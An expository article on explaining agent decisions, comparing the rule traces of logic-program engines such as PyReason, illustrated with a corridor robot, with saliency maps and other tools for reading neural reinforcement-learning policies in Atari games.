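# Rule traces as explanations: what logic-program agents can show that neural policies cannot, and where this fails

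## Rules, policies and what counts as an explanation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a delivery robot or a nurse-scheduling program, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents use a logic program, which derives the next action by applying explicit if-then rules to known facts. Others use a neural network, a large numerical formula whose parameters, called weights, are set by training. A logic program can log which rules it applied and to which objects, but a neural network computes by arithmetic on its weights and leaves no comparable log. How far such a log explains an action depends on what the person asking wants to know.

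### A robot in a corridor

Computer scientists call a set of if-then rules and facts, from which a machine derives conclusions, a logic program. Take a robot that moves along a corridor divided into cells. Its program has two rules and four facts:

```
r1:  near(R,P)  if  at(R,X), next(X,Y), at(P,Y)
r2:  stop(R), one step later,  if  near(R,P), person(P)

at(robot1,b)    next(b,c)    at(ana,c)    person(ana)
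```

Under r1, a thing is near whatever is in the next cell along. Under r2, anything near a person stops one time step later. The facts are that the robot is in cell b and a person called Ana is in cell c.

Cropper and Dumančić (2020) define the vocabulary in *Inductive logic programming at 30*. A predicate is a property or relation, here `at`, `next`, `near`, `person` and `stop`. A constant is the name of a particular object (`robot1`, `ana`, `b`, `c`), and a variable, written with a capital letter, is a placeholder for objects. An atom is a predicate applied to constants or variables, such as `person(ana)` or `near(R,P)`. The atom before the "if" is the head of the rule, and the conditions after it, separated by commas meaning "and", are the body. A fact is an atom without variables that the program takes as true from the start.

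To use r1, the program must first ground it, which means replacing its variables with constants, always the same constant for the same variable. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) treats a program with variables as shorthand for all the variable-free rules its grounding yields. With four variables and four constants, r1 stands for 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 such rules. Most are nonsensical, such as the one in which cell b is located inside Ana. The facts satisfy the body of only one, with R = robot1, P = ana, X = b and Y = c, and from it the program derives `near(robot1,ana)`. Rule r2 has 16 ground versions, of which again only one applies, making `stop(robot1)` true a step later.

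The delay in r2 extends the classical language. *PyReason* (Aditya, Mukherji and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule engine that supports such delays. In one example, two students who take the same class become friends two time steps later.

So far every condition has been positive. Suppose the designer wants the robot to ignore people behind a glass wall and adds `not shielded(P)` to the body of r2. Under negation as failure, the program treats an atom as false if it cannot derive it. No fact mentions shielding and the program cannot derive `shielded(ana)`, so `not shielded(ana)` holds and the robot stops. Cropper and Dumančić point out that the atom must be both missing from the facts and unprovable by any rule. If somebody adds the fact `shielded(ana)`, the conclusion `stop(robot1)` disappears. Logicians call this non-monotonic because new information can remove an old conclusion. With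 r1 and r2 as first written, new facts can only add conclusions.

Negation as failure rests on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement the program cannot show to be true as false. The engine that Aditya and colleagues built instead makes the open-world assumption, which treats such a statement as unknown. It annotates each atom with an interval between 0 and 1: [1,1] for true, [0,0] for false and [0,1] for unknown. An unmentioned atom starts at [0,1].

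The choice between open-world and closed-world reasoning can change what the robot does. If the glass-wall version of r2 requires `shielded(ana)` to have the value [0,0], and no fact states that there is no glass, an open-world engine finds [0,1]. The rule then does not apply, and the robot keeps driving towards Ana. A closed-world program with the same facts would assume there is no glass and stop the robot.

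### Policies and how an agent learns one

A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does. The robot's two rules define part of a policy because they determine when the robot stops, so a policy can itself be a logic program. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and distinguishes policies that people can read directly, such as rules, decision trees or equations, from opaque policies that need a separate explanation after training. Opaque policies are usually neural policies, which means that a neural network computes them.

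Most neural policies for agents come from reinforcement learning. The designer specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and a reward, which is a number that scores each outcome, but writes no rule about stopping. The agent acts, arrives in a new state, receives its reward and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action.

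Q-learning is a standard method. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes a in s and acts well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the robot is in b with Ana in c, and its estimate for driving on is 2. It drives on, bumps into her, and receives a reward of −10. The trial then ends, so there is no future reward to add. With α = 0.5, the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (−10 − 2) = −4. If the estimate for stopping is 0, the robot will now stop in this state, as it would have under r1 and r2.

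The number −4 summarizes what happened when the robot drove on, but it contains no information about Ana, people or adjacent cells. If the estimates are stored in a table, a person can look up which state the number belongs to, but tables only work for small problems. When the states are camera images, deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and computes either the estimates or the action. Each experience then adjusts weights that the network also uses for many other states, so the network has no separate entry for this situation.

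As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Often, no neuron (a single unit of the network) responds only to people, so none corresponds to `person(P)`. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives the example of CLIP, a network that handles both images and text, in which some neurons respond both to pictures of spiders and to written references to Spider-Man. On one hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding each feature in a combination of neurons that overlaps with others.

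So a robot's network may well respond to people without having any weight or neuron that represents only "person". Researchers can sometimes work out what a network computes. For example, the same paper cites small networks trained on modular arithmetic, from which investigators recovered the exact algorithm. But researchers have to do this work after the fact, and somebody has to check the result.

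### Four questions in one "why"

"Why did the robot stop?" can mean at least four things: how the program derived the conclusion, why the robot stopped instead of doing something else, what would have changed the outcome, or why anyone should accept the rule. A trace, the time-ordered log of which rules applied to which constants, answers the first question directly, but answering the other three requires more than the log.

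The derivation shows that the robot stopped because r2 applied to robot1 and Ana. The condition `near(robot1,ana)` held because r1 applied to the two of them and to cells b and c, and everything else was a given fact. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) gives a formal counterpart from answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for whole sets of atoms that fit the rules. The support of an atom in such a set consists of the rules that have the atom in their head and a true body. An engine that logs rules as it applies them already has this information, and nobody has to reconstruct the computation that produced the stop because the log describes it.

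However, people who ask why something happened (the fact) usually have an alternative in mind (the foil). *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning, uses the example of a barn that burned down. "Because it had oxygen in it" is correct but useless, since the neighbouring barns had oxygen too and did not burn. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that a good answer cites a cause that is in the history of the fact and missing from the history of the foil. The robot's trace lists `next(b,c)` and `at(ana,c)` side by side as conditions of r1, without marking Ana's position as the informative one and the layout of the corridor as background, like the oxygen. If the foil is "turn left", the log does not help, because no rule in the program mentions turning.

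Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, show what a rule-based agent has to do to answer such a question. Their agent schedules nurses' shifts and incurs a penalty for each norm it violates (they call the norms "policies", in the everyday sense). A user asks why a nurse named Zelda has 3 February off. The program turns the question into a constraint that forbids this day off, reruns the whole scheduling problem, and checks the penalties in the new schedule. The new schedule has a 3-point penalty for breaking the norm that Zelda's first day off should be a Saturday, and the program gives this violation as the explanation. The original run contained no such penalty because the agent had avoided it.

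A second run can take a long time. When the user asked why another nurse, Howard, did not have the day shift on 8 February, the solver could not finish searching the possible schedules within the five-second limit, so the program used the best one found by then. It then reported that all possible schedules would violate a norm, and noted that other schedules might violate different ones. Because the search was unfinished, it did not support the claim about all schedules.

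Other researchers also treat the contrast as a separate problem. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define it as computing causes for both the fact and the foil and then comparing them. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. He had to extend an existing mechanism for answering "why did you do X?" before it could answer "why X instead of F?", but the extension led to shorter explanations.

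A related but different question is what would have changed the outcome. To answer it, a person varies the situation and watches the action. The trace seems to give part of the answer, since r1 would no longer apply to Ana if `at(ana,c)` were removed. But the robot would still stop if a second person, Ben, also stood in c, because r1 and r2 would apply to him too. A complete log would show both derivations, while an explanation that followed only Ana's would mislead. To test the effect of a fact that was never there, such as a glass wall, somebody has to add it and run the program again.

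The same question makes sense for a neural policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes the usual answer as a state similar to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. Such states can be hard to produce. Saulières shows one that a generative network made to explain why an agent playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man moved right and not left. Ms. Pac-Man was missing from the picture, so a viewer learns little about what would have made the agent move left.

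The remaining possibility is that the rule itself is wrong. Suppose Ana walks into b while Ben stands in c. The program derives `near(ana,ben)` and then `stop(ana)`, because neither rule requires R to be a robot. The trace is complete and every step is valid. The error is in the rules the designer wrote, and a person has to know what the rules were for to see it.

Most doubtful rules are less obviously wrong. Aditya and colleagues simulate supply-chain trouble in a network of 10,893 companies with the rule that a company is disrupted if at least half its suppliers were disrupted one step earlier. Starting from the 1,599 American companies, the disruption reaches 3,336 companies worldwide. A trace can account for each disrupted company, but it doesn't justify the threshold of one half. They write that in practice such a rule would be learned or come from an expert. The builders of early expert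 systems had the same problem when users asked for the reasons behind the rules.

This is separate from the distinction that *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review on robots, draws between local and global questions. A local question is about one decision, and a global one is about how the robot decides in general. Anyone who can read r1 and r2 can answer the global question about stopping, but still doesn't know why the robot should stop one cell away from a person rather than three.

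When a program has learned its rules from examples, we can also point to those examples as a reason for the rules. Cropper and Dumančić describe a toy task with four people, one of them happy, and six candidate rules. Only one candidate covers the happy person and excludes the other three. It says that a person is happy if they build with Lego for a living and enjoy Lego. That fit is a reason for choosing this rule over the other five, but it is weak evidence about whether a fifth person is happy.

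## How a rule engine records which rule fired, when and on what

A person can follow the corridor robot's two rule applications on paper, but a program with thousands of facts needs an engine that records them. PyReason, an open-source engine built by Aditya and colleagues, can log each change as it reasons. *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (Mukherji, Patil and colleagues, 2025) sets out the logic behind its current version. The logic is non-Markovian, meaning that the next state can depend on earlier states as well as the present one, because a rule's effect may arrive several time steps after its conditions held.

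### From the facts to the fixpoint

PyReason works forwards, from the facts to what follows from them. It represents the world as a graph in which constants are nodes and a relation between two constants is an edge, so every predicate applies to either one or two constants. In the robot's program, the predicates `person` and `stop` label nodes, and `at`, `next` and `near` label edges.

A run starts with the clock at 0 and every atom at [0,1], meaning unknown. The engine puts the facts on a list of pending changes, each with the time it takes effect. It then writes the changes due at time 0 into a table of current values. The atom `at(robot1,b)` goes from [0,1] to [1,1], and so do the other three facts.

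Next, the engine looks for groundings that satisfy the body of a rule. It takes the conditions of r1 one at a time. The robot in b and Ana in c both match `at(R,X)`. Only the pair b and c matches `next(X,Y)`, so X must be b, which rules out Ana as R. The last condition, `at(P,Y)`, is matched only by Ana, who is in c, so P is Ana. The engine has now found the only grounding that satisfies the body of r1, without listing all 256.

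For each grounding it finds, the engine computes the head's annotation. In r1 and r2 this is always [1,1], but a rule can also calculate it from the annotations in the body. In one of Aditya and colleagues' examples, a student with a grade of at least L in a class has expertise of at least 0.6 × L in the subject, so a grade of [0.9,1] gives expertise of [0.54,1]. If several conditions have uncertain values, the designer has to choose a function to combine them.

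Rule r1 has no delay, so `near(robot1,ana)` becomes true at time 0. Mukherji and colleagues call such rules immediate and think of their delay as infinitesimally small. The engine writes the new value, logs the change and searches again, since the new atom may satisfy the body of another rule. Here it satisfies the body of r2, which has a delay of one step, so the engine puts `stop(robot1)` on the pending list for time 1. Nothing else is due at time 0, so the engine has reached the fixpoint for that time. It moves the clock to 1, takes `stop(robot1)` off the list and makes it true.

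Rules in the same program can have different delays. Mukherji and colleagues give the example of a patrol car that reaches the place to its left after one step and an officer on foot who reaches the place to the right after two. Two further rules make the atoms placing them at the starting point false after one step, so at time 1 the officer has left the start but has not arrived anywhere. If the program contained a place between the start and the officer's destination, the atom placing the officer there would have the value [0,1].

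### The operator in symbols

Logicians describe this procedure with a fixpoint operator. PyReason's *Understanding Key Concepts* defines it informally as a function that takes a set of atoms and returns the same set plus any atoms that one application of a rule can derive. Applying it repeatedly until the set stops changing gives the fixpoint.

The operator for atoms with truth values comes from the theory of generalized annotated programs, which Michael Kifer and V. S. Subrahmanian developed in 1992. In these programs each atom carries a value from an ordered set. As Aditya and colleagues restate the main result, the operator starts with the lowest value for every atom, and its least fixpoint contains exactly the atomic consequences of the program. Mukherji and colleagues extend the operator to rules with delays.

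In their notation, an interpretation I assigns an interval I(g,t) to each ground atom g at each time t. The expression μ ⊑ ν means that interval ν lies inside μ and therefore ranks higher, as in [0,1] ⊑ [0.6,1] ⊑ [1,1]. The interpretation satisfies the condition g:μ at time t if μ ⊑ I(g,t). A current value of [0.8,1] therefore satisfies g:[0.6,1], but [0.5,1] does not.

The operator, Γ, turns one interpretation into the next:

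Γ(I)(g₀,t) = sup( {I(g₀,t)} ∪ {μ₀ : some ground rule has the head g₀:μ₀, a delay Δt ≤ t, and a body that I satisfies at time t − Δt} )

The set contains the atom's existing value and every value that a rule now gives it. The supremum, sup, is the lowest interval that ranks at least as high as all of these, which is their overlap. For example, `stop(robot1)` at time 1 has the old value [0,1]. When `near(robot1,ana)` is true at time 0, r2 contributes [1,1], so the overlap is [1,1]. If one rule contributed [0,0] and another [1,1], there would be no overlap and therefore no supremum, and the program would contain a contradiction.

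As defined, Γ revises all atoms at all times at once. PyReason instead works through the time steps in order and, to save memory, keeps only the current values. The result is the same because no rule has a negative delay, so later steps cannot change earlier values. But users can find past values only in the trace.

Mukherji and colleagues prove that if a program is consistent, meaning that at least one interpretation satisfies all its rules and facts, the least fixpoint of Γ gives an atom a particular value exactly when the program entails that the atom has that value. They also prove that the engine reaches this fixpoint in at most h × |A| × t applications of Γ, where h is the length of the longest chain of ever narrower intervals, |A| is the number of ground atoms and t is the number of time points. This bound holds because every application before the fixpoint narrows at least one interval,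 and each interval can narrow only a limited number of times.

For the robot, the only values are unknown, true and false, so h is 2. Four constants give 3 × 16 ground atoms for the three binary predicates and 2 × 4 for the two unary ones, or 56 in total. Over two time points, the limit is 2 × 56 × 2 = 224 applications. The robot needs two, one for `near` and one for `stop`, plus a third to confirm nothing else changes.

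### What a row contains

Written out by hand in PyReason's format, the robot's trace looks like this:

| Time | Operation | Constants | Predicate | Old value | New value | Rule fired | Constants that satisfied the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | robot1, b | at | [0,1] | [1,1] | | |
| 0 | 0 | b, c | next | [0,1] | [1,1] | | |
| 0 | 0 | ana, c | at | [0,1] | [1,1] | | |
| 0 | 0 | ana | person | [0,1] | [1,1] | | |
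| 0 | 1 | robot1, ana | near | [0,1] | [1,1] | r1 | (robot1, b), (b, c), (ana, c) |
| 1 | 2 | robot1 | stop | [0,1] | [1,1] | r2 | (robot1, ana), ana |

An empty "rule fired" cell means that the row records a fact. The operation column counts applications of Γ and does not reset at each new time step. A chain of immediate rules can fire within one time step, and only this count shows their order.

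The time column shows when a change took effect, which for a delayed rule is later than when its conditions held. In an airport example from PyReason's documentation, a rule with a one-step delay infers a connection between Vnukovo and Riga. The rule's conditions hold at time 0, but the trace row lists time 1.

The last column of the table depends on a PyReason setting called `atom_trace`, which is off by default. PyReason's *Settings* warns that turning it on can use a lot of memory and slow down the run for large graphs. A comment in the PyReason source code calls it "very memory heavy", but neither source gives a figure.

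Without the column, the row for `near` would still name the robot and Ana, because both appear in the head of r1, but it would leave out the cells. The row for `stop` would show that r2 stopped robot1, but not which person the robot stopped for, because the variable P appears only in the body of r2. A reader could work out that it was Ana by rebuilding the values at time 0 from the earlier rows and checking which constants satisfy the body. That is easy in a corridor with one person, but in a crowded one it would mean repeating the engine's search.

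The four fact rows can be missing as well. If the user loads the facts as graph attributes, PyReason leaves them out of the trace unless `save_graph_attributes_to_trace` is on, because a graph may have many attributes. A user who turns off `store_interpretation_changes`, which is on by default, to save memory loses the trace and can't view the results. The user has to choose all of these settings before the run.

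The `persistent` setting also changes the number of rows. It is off by default, so PyReason resets every value to [0,1] at the start of each time step, except for facts that stay fixed throughout. The table above assumes that `persistent` is on. With it off, the engine would derive and log `near(robot1,ana)` again at time 1. In a documented example about customers, their cars and their pets, the same five inferences about customers appear at each of five time steps, so 25 of the 31 rows in the node trace contain only five different conclusions.

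PyReason writes the log as two tables, one for nodes and one for edges, so the robot's `stop` is in a different file from the `near` that caused it. Each row contains the rule's name but not its text, so the trace is of little use without the matching version of the program. If two rules have the same name, PyReason warns the user that the trace will be ambiguous.

### From the log to a proof tree

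Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, works in the opposite direction from PyReason. The user asks whether robot1 stops, and the system looks for a rule whose head matches the question, here r2. It then tries to prove the conditions of r2 one after another, which leads it to r1 and from there to the facts. If an attempt fails, the system goes back and tries another rule or another constant. Computer scientists call this backward chaining. The steps that succeed form a proof tree:

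```
stop(robot1) at time 1            r2
├── near(robot1,ana) at time 0    r1
│   ├── at(robot1,b)              fact
│   ├── next(b,c)                 fact
│   └── at(ana,c)                 fact
└── person(ana)                   fact
```

An ordinary Prolog system prints only the answer, so a programmer who wants the tree has to add code to record it. Including times in the tree also takes extra work. Mukherji and colleagues point out that Prolog isn't designed for reasoning about time, although a programmer can encode it, for instance by giving each predicate an extra argument.

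For the original robot example, the log and the proof tree contain the same six atoms. They differ when the program also derives facts unrelated to the question. Suppose Ben is standing in another cell, d, after c. Because r2 applies to people as well as robots, the log now also contains `near(ana,ben)` and `stop(ana)`. The proof tree for `stop(robot1)` doesn't change, so someone who asked only about the robot would not notice the faulty rule. The log includes the extra atoms, but someone who wants to know why the robot stopped has to pick out the relevant rows.

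A reader can trace a conclusion by working backwards from it. A classroom example from Aditya and colleagues has enough steps to show this. John takes English at times 1 and 2, Mary takes it at times 2 and 3, and Mary and Phil are friends throughout. One rule makes classmates friends after two time steps, and another makes two people friends one time step after they have a friend in common. PyReason concludes that John and Phil are friends at time 5.

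The row for this conclusion lists the friend-of-a-friend rule, with Mary as the common friend. That rule has a delay of 1, so the reader looks up its conditions at time 4. The friendship between Mary and Phil is a fact. The friendship between John and Mary has its own row at time 4, which lists the classmates rule with English as the class. That rule has a delay of 2, so the reader goes to time 2, when John and Mary both took English. Only facts are left, so the tree is complete. A reader who ignored the delay and looked at time 4 would not find either of them in the class.

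This search always ends, because each step leads to an earlier time or, for immediate rules, to an earlier operation at the same time. But it may have to trace more than one rule for a single value. If one rule gives an atom the interval [0.5,1] and another gives it [0,0.8], its value becomes [0.5,0.8], and the proof of that value needs a branch for each rule.

A single row can also combine several groundings. PyReason's *Counterfactual Reasoning* explains that a rule fires once for each combination of nodes that satisfies its body. But the log has one row for each change to the head, and that row lists all the matching constants together. In a trace that Aditya and colleagues print, a pet-food company looks for customers in a social network. A person becomes a fully relevant target if they have a fully relevant friend with the same kind of pet. The row for person 757646 lists two friends,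 423053 and 548848, in the first column, but the pet column shows a cat only for 548848. The row therefore includes 423053 even though that friendship doesn't support the conclusion. To see this, a reader has to compare the columns and keep only the constants that fit all the conditions at once.

The log can also omit one of several proofs of the same conclusion. PyReason describes the trace as a list of every change to the values. Suppose a third rule stops the robot when its battery is low, and the battery runs low just as the robot reaches Ana. Whichever stopping rule is applied first changes `stop(robot1)` to [1,1]. The other leaves the value unchanged, so by that description it adds no row. The tree that a reader recovers from the log is then a correct proof of the stop, but the log omits the second proof.

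### What a person can rely on

Each row that names a rule describes a valid application of that rule, meaning that the values at the time satisfied the body and the head received the annotation the rule prescribes. With `atom_trace` on, a reader can check this row by row against the program text without having to trust the engine. The trace is also faithful to the computation, because the engine writes each row when it makes the change. If the program is consistent, then by the theorem above every conclusion also follows from the rules and facts. But the facts themselves can be wrong. If a sensor wrongly places Ana in cell c, the robot stops unnecessarily even though every row is valid.

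The theorem is about Γ, though, not the software. By default, PyReason runs an optimized engine that updates values incrementally. It also includes one that follows the original fixpoint procedure, which the documentation recommends for validation. A user who doubts a result can run both and compare the results.

Somebody else can also repeat the run. Γ is deterministic and a consistent program has only one least fixpoint, so the same rules, facts and settings lead to the same values. The record has to include the settings because the same rules may end in different values under a different `update_mode`. The default narrows the old interval to its overlap with the new one, while the alternative, "override", replaces the old interval with the new one.

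A person can also change the program and run it again. PyReason has no built-in command for "what if" questions, and its documentation recommends running the program on a modified copy and comparing the two results. Its example applies four rules to a network of three machines. A machine is at risk if it runs software with a known security flaw, a machine at risk is vulnerable, a vulnerable machine is compromised, and one can have little confidence that a compromised machine has been patched. In the first run, all three machines are at risk. The second run omits the edge between the web server and a flawed version of the program sudo. The web server loses all four conclusions, and the other two machines keep theirs.

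The same method works for a rule. To repair the fault that makes Ana stop, the designer can add the condition `robot(R)` to r2 and the fact `robot(robot1)` to the program. The new trace no longer has a row for `stop(ana)` but still has the row for `stop(robot1)`. The designer can also compare every other row to see whether the repair changed anything else. The comparison shows how the program's conclusions change, but the real robot will behave accordingly only if the rules describe the corridor correctly.

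### When conclusions contradict each other

Before PyReason writes a new interval, it compares it with the current one. If the two do not overlap, there is a contradiction. Mukherji and colleagues prove that Γ finds such a contradiction if and only if the program is inconsistent, and that it does so after a finite number of applications. Until then, or until the fixpoint, nobody can conclude that the program is consistent. Their printed condition is slightly too broad because it covers any two intervals where neither contains the other. This includes [0,0.8] and [0.5,1], which overlap and so do not contradict each other. Their proof and the pseudocode from Aditya and colleagues use the narrower condition that the intervals do not overlap.

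PyReason's *Cybersecurity Inconsistency Tutorial* uses the same computer network to show what the log contains in such a case. A patch database lists the development server as well patched, with a confidence of [0.9,1]. But the server runs flawed software, so the four rules fire in turn, and the last one assigns a confidence of [0,0.2]. The row for this change names the last rule, has "False" in the "Consistent" column, and includes a message giving the two conflicting intervals. Aditya and colleagues say that users can see in the trace the precise cause of a contradiction.

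The row shows where the two intervals met, but not which of them is wrong. The documentation suggests removing each fact in turn to see whether the contradiction disappears. It disappears without the entry from the patch database, but it would also disappear without the edge between the server and its flawed software, because then the rules would not fire. The database may be out of date, the list of installed software may be wrong, or the last rule may be too crude. Removing one fact at a time can also miss the source. If two databases listed the server as patched, removing either entry would leave the contradiction in place.

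After logging a contradiction, PyReason resets the atom to [0,1] (unknown) and continues, to stop the error from spreading. An unknown atom can't satisfy a condition that requires a definite value, whereas in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The atom used to stay fixed at [0,1] for the rest of the run, according to Aditya and colleagues (2023), but now stays fixed for one time step, according to the log messages in the current documentation.

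With the shorter reset, a contradiction can leave no sign in the final result. In another documented example, the user adds the fact that a workstation is not at risk, [0,0], although the rules derive that it is, [1,1]. PyReason resets the atom to [0,1], but at the next time step the added fact applies again and the final value is [0,0]. A query about an atom that the engine never derived also returns [0,1], the same value as for an atom that it has just reset. In both cases a user needs the trace to tell what happened.

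The tutorial gives an odd result for a flaw in sudo. The flaw has an official severity of 0.78, while source A rates it at [0,8,1] and source B at [0,0.1]. In the log, the official score already clashes with A's rating, since 0.78 lies just outside A's interval, although the tutorial presents the conflict as one between A and B. PyReason then resets the severity to [0,1], yet the final output is B's rating of [0,0.1], and the tutorial does not explain why. This value would make sense if the engine accepted B's rating after the reset, but according to the log message the atom is fixed for that time step. A serious flaw is therefore given a very low severity, and somebody who looked only at the output would have no reason to question it.

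Contradictions can also involve two different predicates. A designer can declare that two predicates exclude each other by adding them to PyReason's *Inconsistent Predicate List*. An interval [l,u] for one then sets the other to [1−u,1−l]. The cybersecurity tutorial lists "vulnerable" and "patched" as such a pair. A database gives the web server [0.9,1] for "patched", which sets "vulnerable" to [0,0.1]. When a scanner then reports [0.9,1] for "vulnerable", PyReason resets both atoms. The trace rows for both resets name the scanner's report as the cause, but only because it arrived second.

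A reset could be dangerous for the robot in the corridor. Suppose a camera identifies Ana as a person, but a badge reader reports that she is not one. PyReason resets `person(ana)` to [0,1], so r2 does not apply and the robot keeps driving. The designer can't catch this case with a rule that requires the value [0,1], because every interval satisfies that condition. The setting `abort_on_inconsistency`, off by default, makes PyReason end the run at the first contradiction. The designer then has to decide separately what the robot should do when its program has not reached a conclusion.

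## What can be read from a neural policy

A neural network is also a program. It applies fixed arithmetic, so the same weights and input give the same output. An engineer can log every number it computes along the way (the activations), and anyone who has the weights can check the log by repeating the arithmetic. This log is as faithful as PyReason's. A logic program may differ in having a trace that people can read, but that depends on the program, and researchers have also found ways to read parts of some networks.

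### A log of every activation

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) studies a network that plays it. The network has three main layers, each of which runs three times per move. Each run produces six arrays, each with 32 numbers for every square of a 10 × 10 board. One move therefore produces 3 × 3 × 6 × 32 × 100 = 172,800 activations, compared with six rows in the corridor robot's trace. The 172,800 excludes the parts of the network that take in the image and pick the move.

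Length is only part of the problem. A designer named the predicates and constants in the robot's trace, but nobody assigned meanings to the positions in the network's arrays. Nearly all the weights in a network contribute to every output, whereas only two of the robot's 272 ground rules applied. It was also easy to see what adding `robot(R)` to r2 would change. The Sokoban network uses each weight at every square of every board, so somebody who changes one can rarely predict the effect.

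A logic program isn't automatically transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also considers the transparency of the training algorithm, for example whether anyone can prove that it will converge to a single solution.

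The corridor program is simulatable, but a program with a hundred thousand rules isn't. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that the size of a model can grow much faster than the work needed for one result. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no tests can have more than a million endpoints, but each decision takes only 20 tests. Similarly, a huge rule base may produce a six-line proof, which a person can check without knowing what the program will do in the next situation.

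Decomposability depends on the vocabulary. If a program's predicates have names like `p17` and nobody knows what they stand for, its trace is hardly easier to read than a list of activations. A part can also look clearer on its own than it is. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age. Rules with negation have a similar problem, because the effect of `not shielded(P)` depends on every rule that could derive `shielded(P)`.

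A logic program is readable to the extent that someone has kept its predicates meaningful and its derivations short, and training does not ensure the equivalent of either in a neural network.

### What saliency maps show

The most common tool for image-based agents is the saliency map, a heat map over the input image showing which regions most influence the output. One method is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again, and record how much the output changes. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or paint over a whole object in the background colour. If blurring Ana lowered a neural robot's estimate for stopping, the map would highlight the area where she stands.

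Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, in 11 of the 90 papers they examined. In all 46, the researchers took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such explanations in versions of Atari games whose state an experimenter can change. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents were widely thought to have learned to aim at a "tunnel" through the wall of bricks. The maps seemed to support this, since the tunnel was bright. If that explanation were right, the brightness would follow the tunnel when the bricks were moved sideways. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they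 moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to track where it was in the game. The experimenters altered the displayed score in four ways, for instance by freezing it or replacing it with random values. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died earlier, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The agent did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the map did not show when this dependence would hurt it. In the last test, enemies near the player looked brighter to a human viewer. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

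Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their evidence comes from two games and one kind of agent, so it does not show how often such explanations are wrong. However, part of their argument applies more widely. Blurring a patch produces an image the game would never produce, and the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network handles real images.

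Later work has not settled how to measure the quality of a map. One well-known test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned, since a map that doesn't can't explain the network. But in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some failures on this test may come from the tasks the testers chose and not from the maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes itself as the first computational comparison of how well different maps reflect the reasoning of deep reinforcement learning agents. It notes that earlier tests of hypotheses about such agents relied on people inspecting the maps by eye.

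### The opponent's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball to an opponent that the game controls. Agents learn to play it very well, and their saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was still on the screen.

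The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated, so an agent can place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's and largely ignore the ball. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. It works as long as the correlation holds, so the training score does not reveal it. The maps marked both the opponent's paddle and the ball, and a viewer who knows how people play Pong will assume that the agent relies on the ball.

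Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut because they had also built an agent whose decisions they could read. It takes a list of the objects on the screen and computes relations between them using functions that people chose in advance, such as distance and speed. It then picks an action with a decision tree distilled from a small neural network. In one Pong state, the tests in the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and didn't involve the ball. This agent had learned the same shortcut as the neural agents and also failed when the opponent disappeared.

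Being readable did not make the agent better at Pong, but it let the designers see what was wrong with it. They removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. This was easier here than it would be elsewhere. The object positions came almost without error from the game's memory, so the agent did not have to recognize anything in an image. The designers also knew Pong well enough to see that a player who doesn't watch the ball is making a mistake.

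The problem seen in Pong also occurs in other games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) created more than 200 variations of Atari games by changing values in the game's memory. Most of the variations make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation keeps all the cars still. This matters because a worse score on a harder game would only show that the game is harder.

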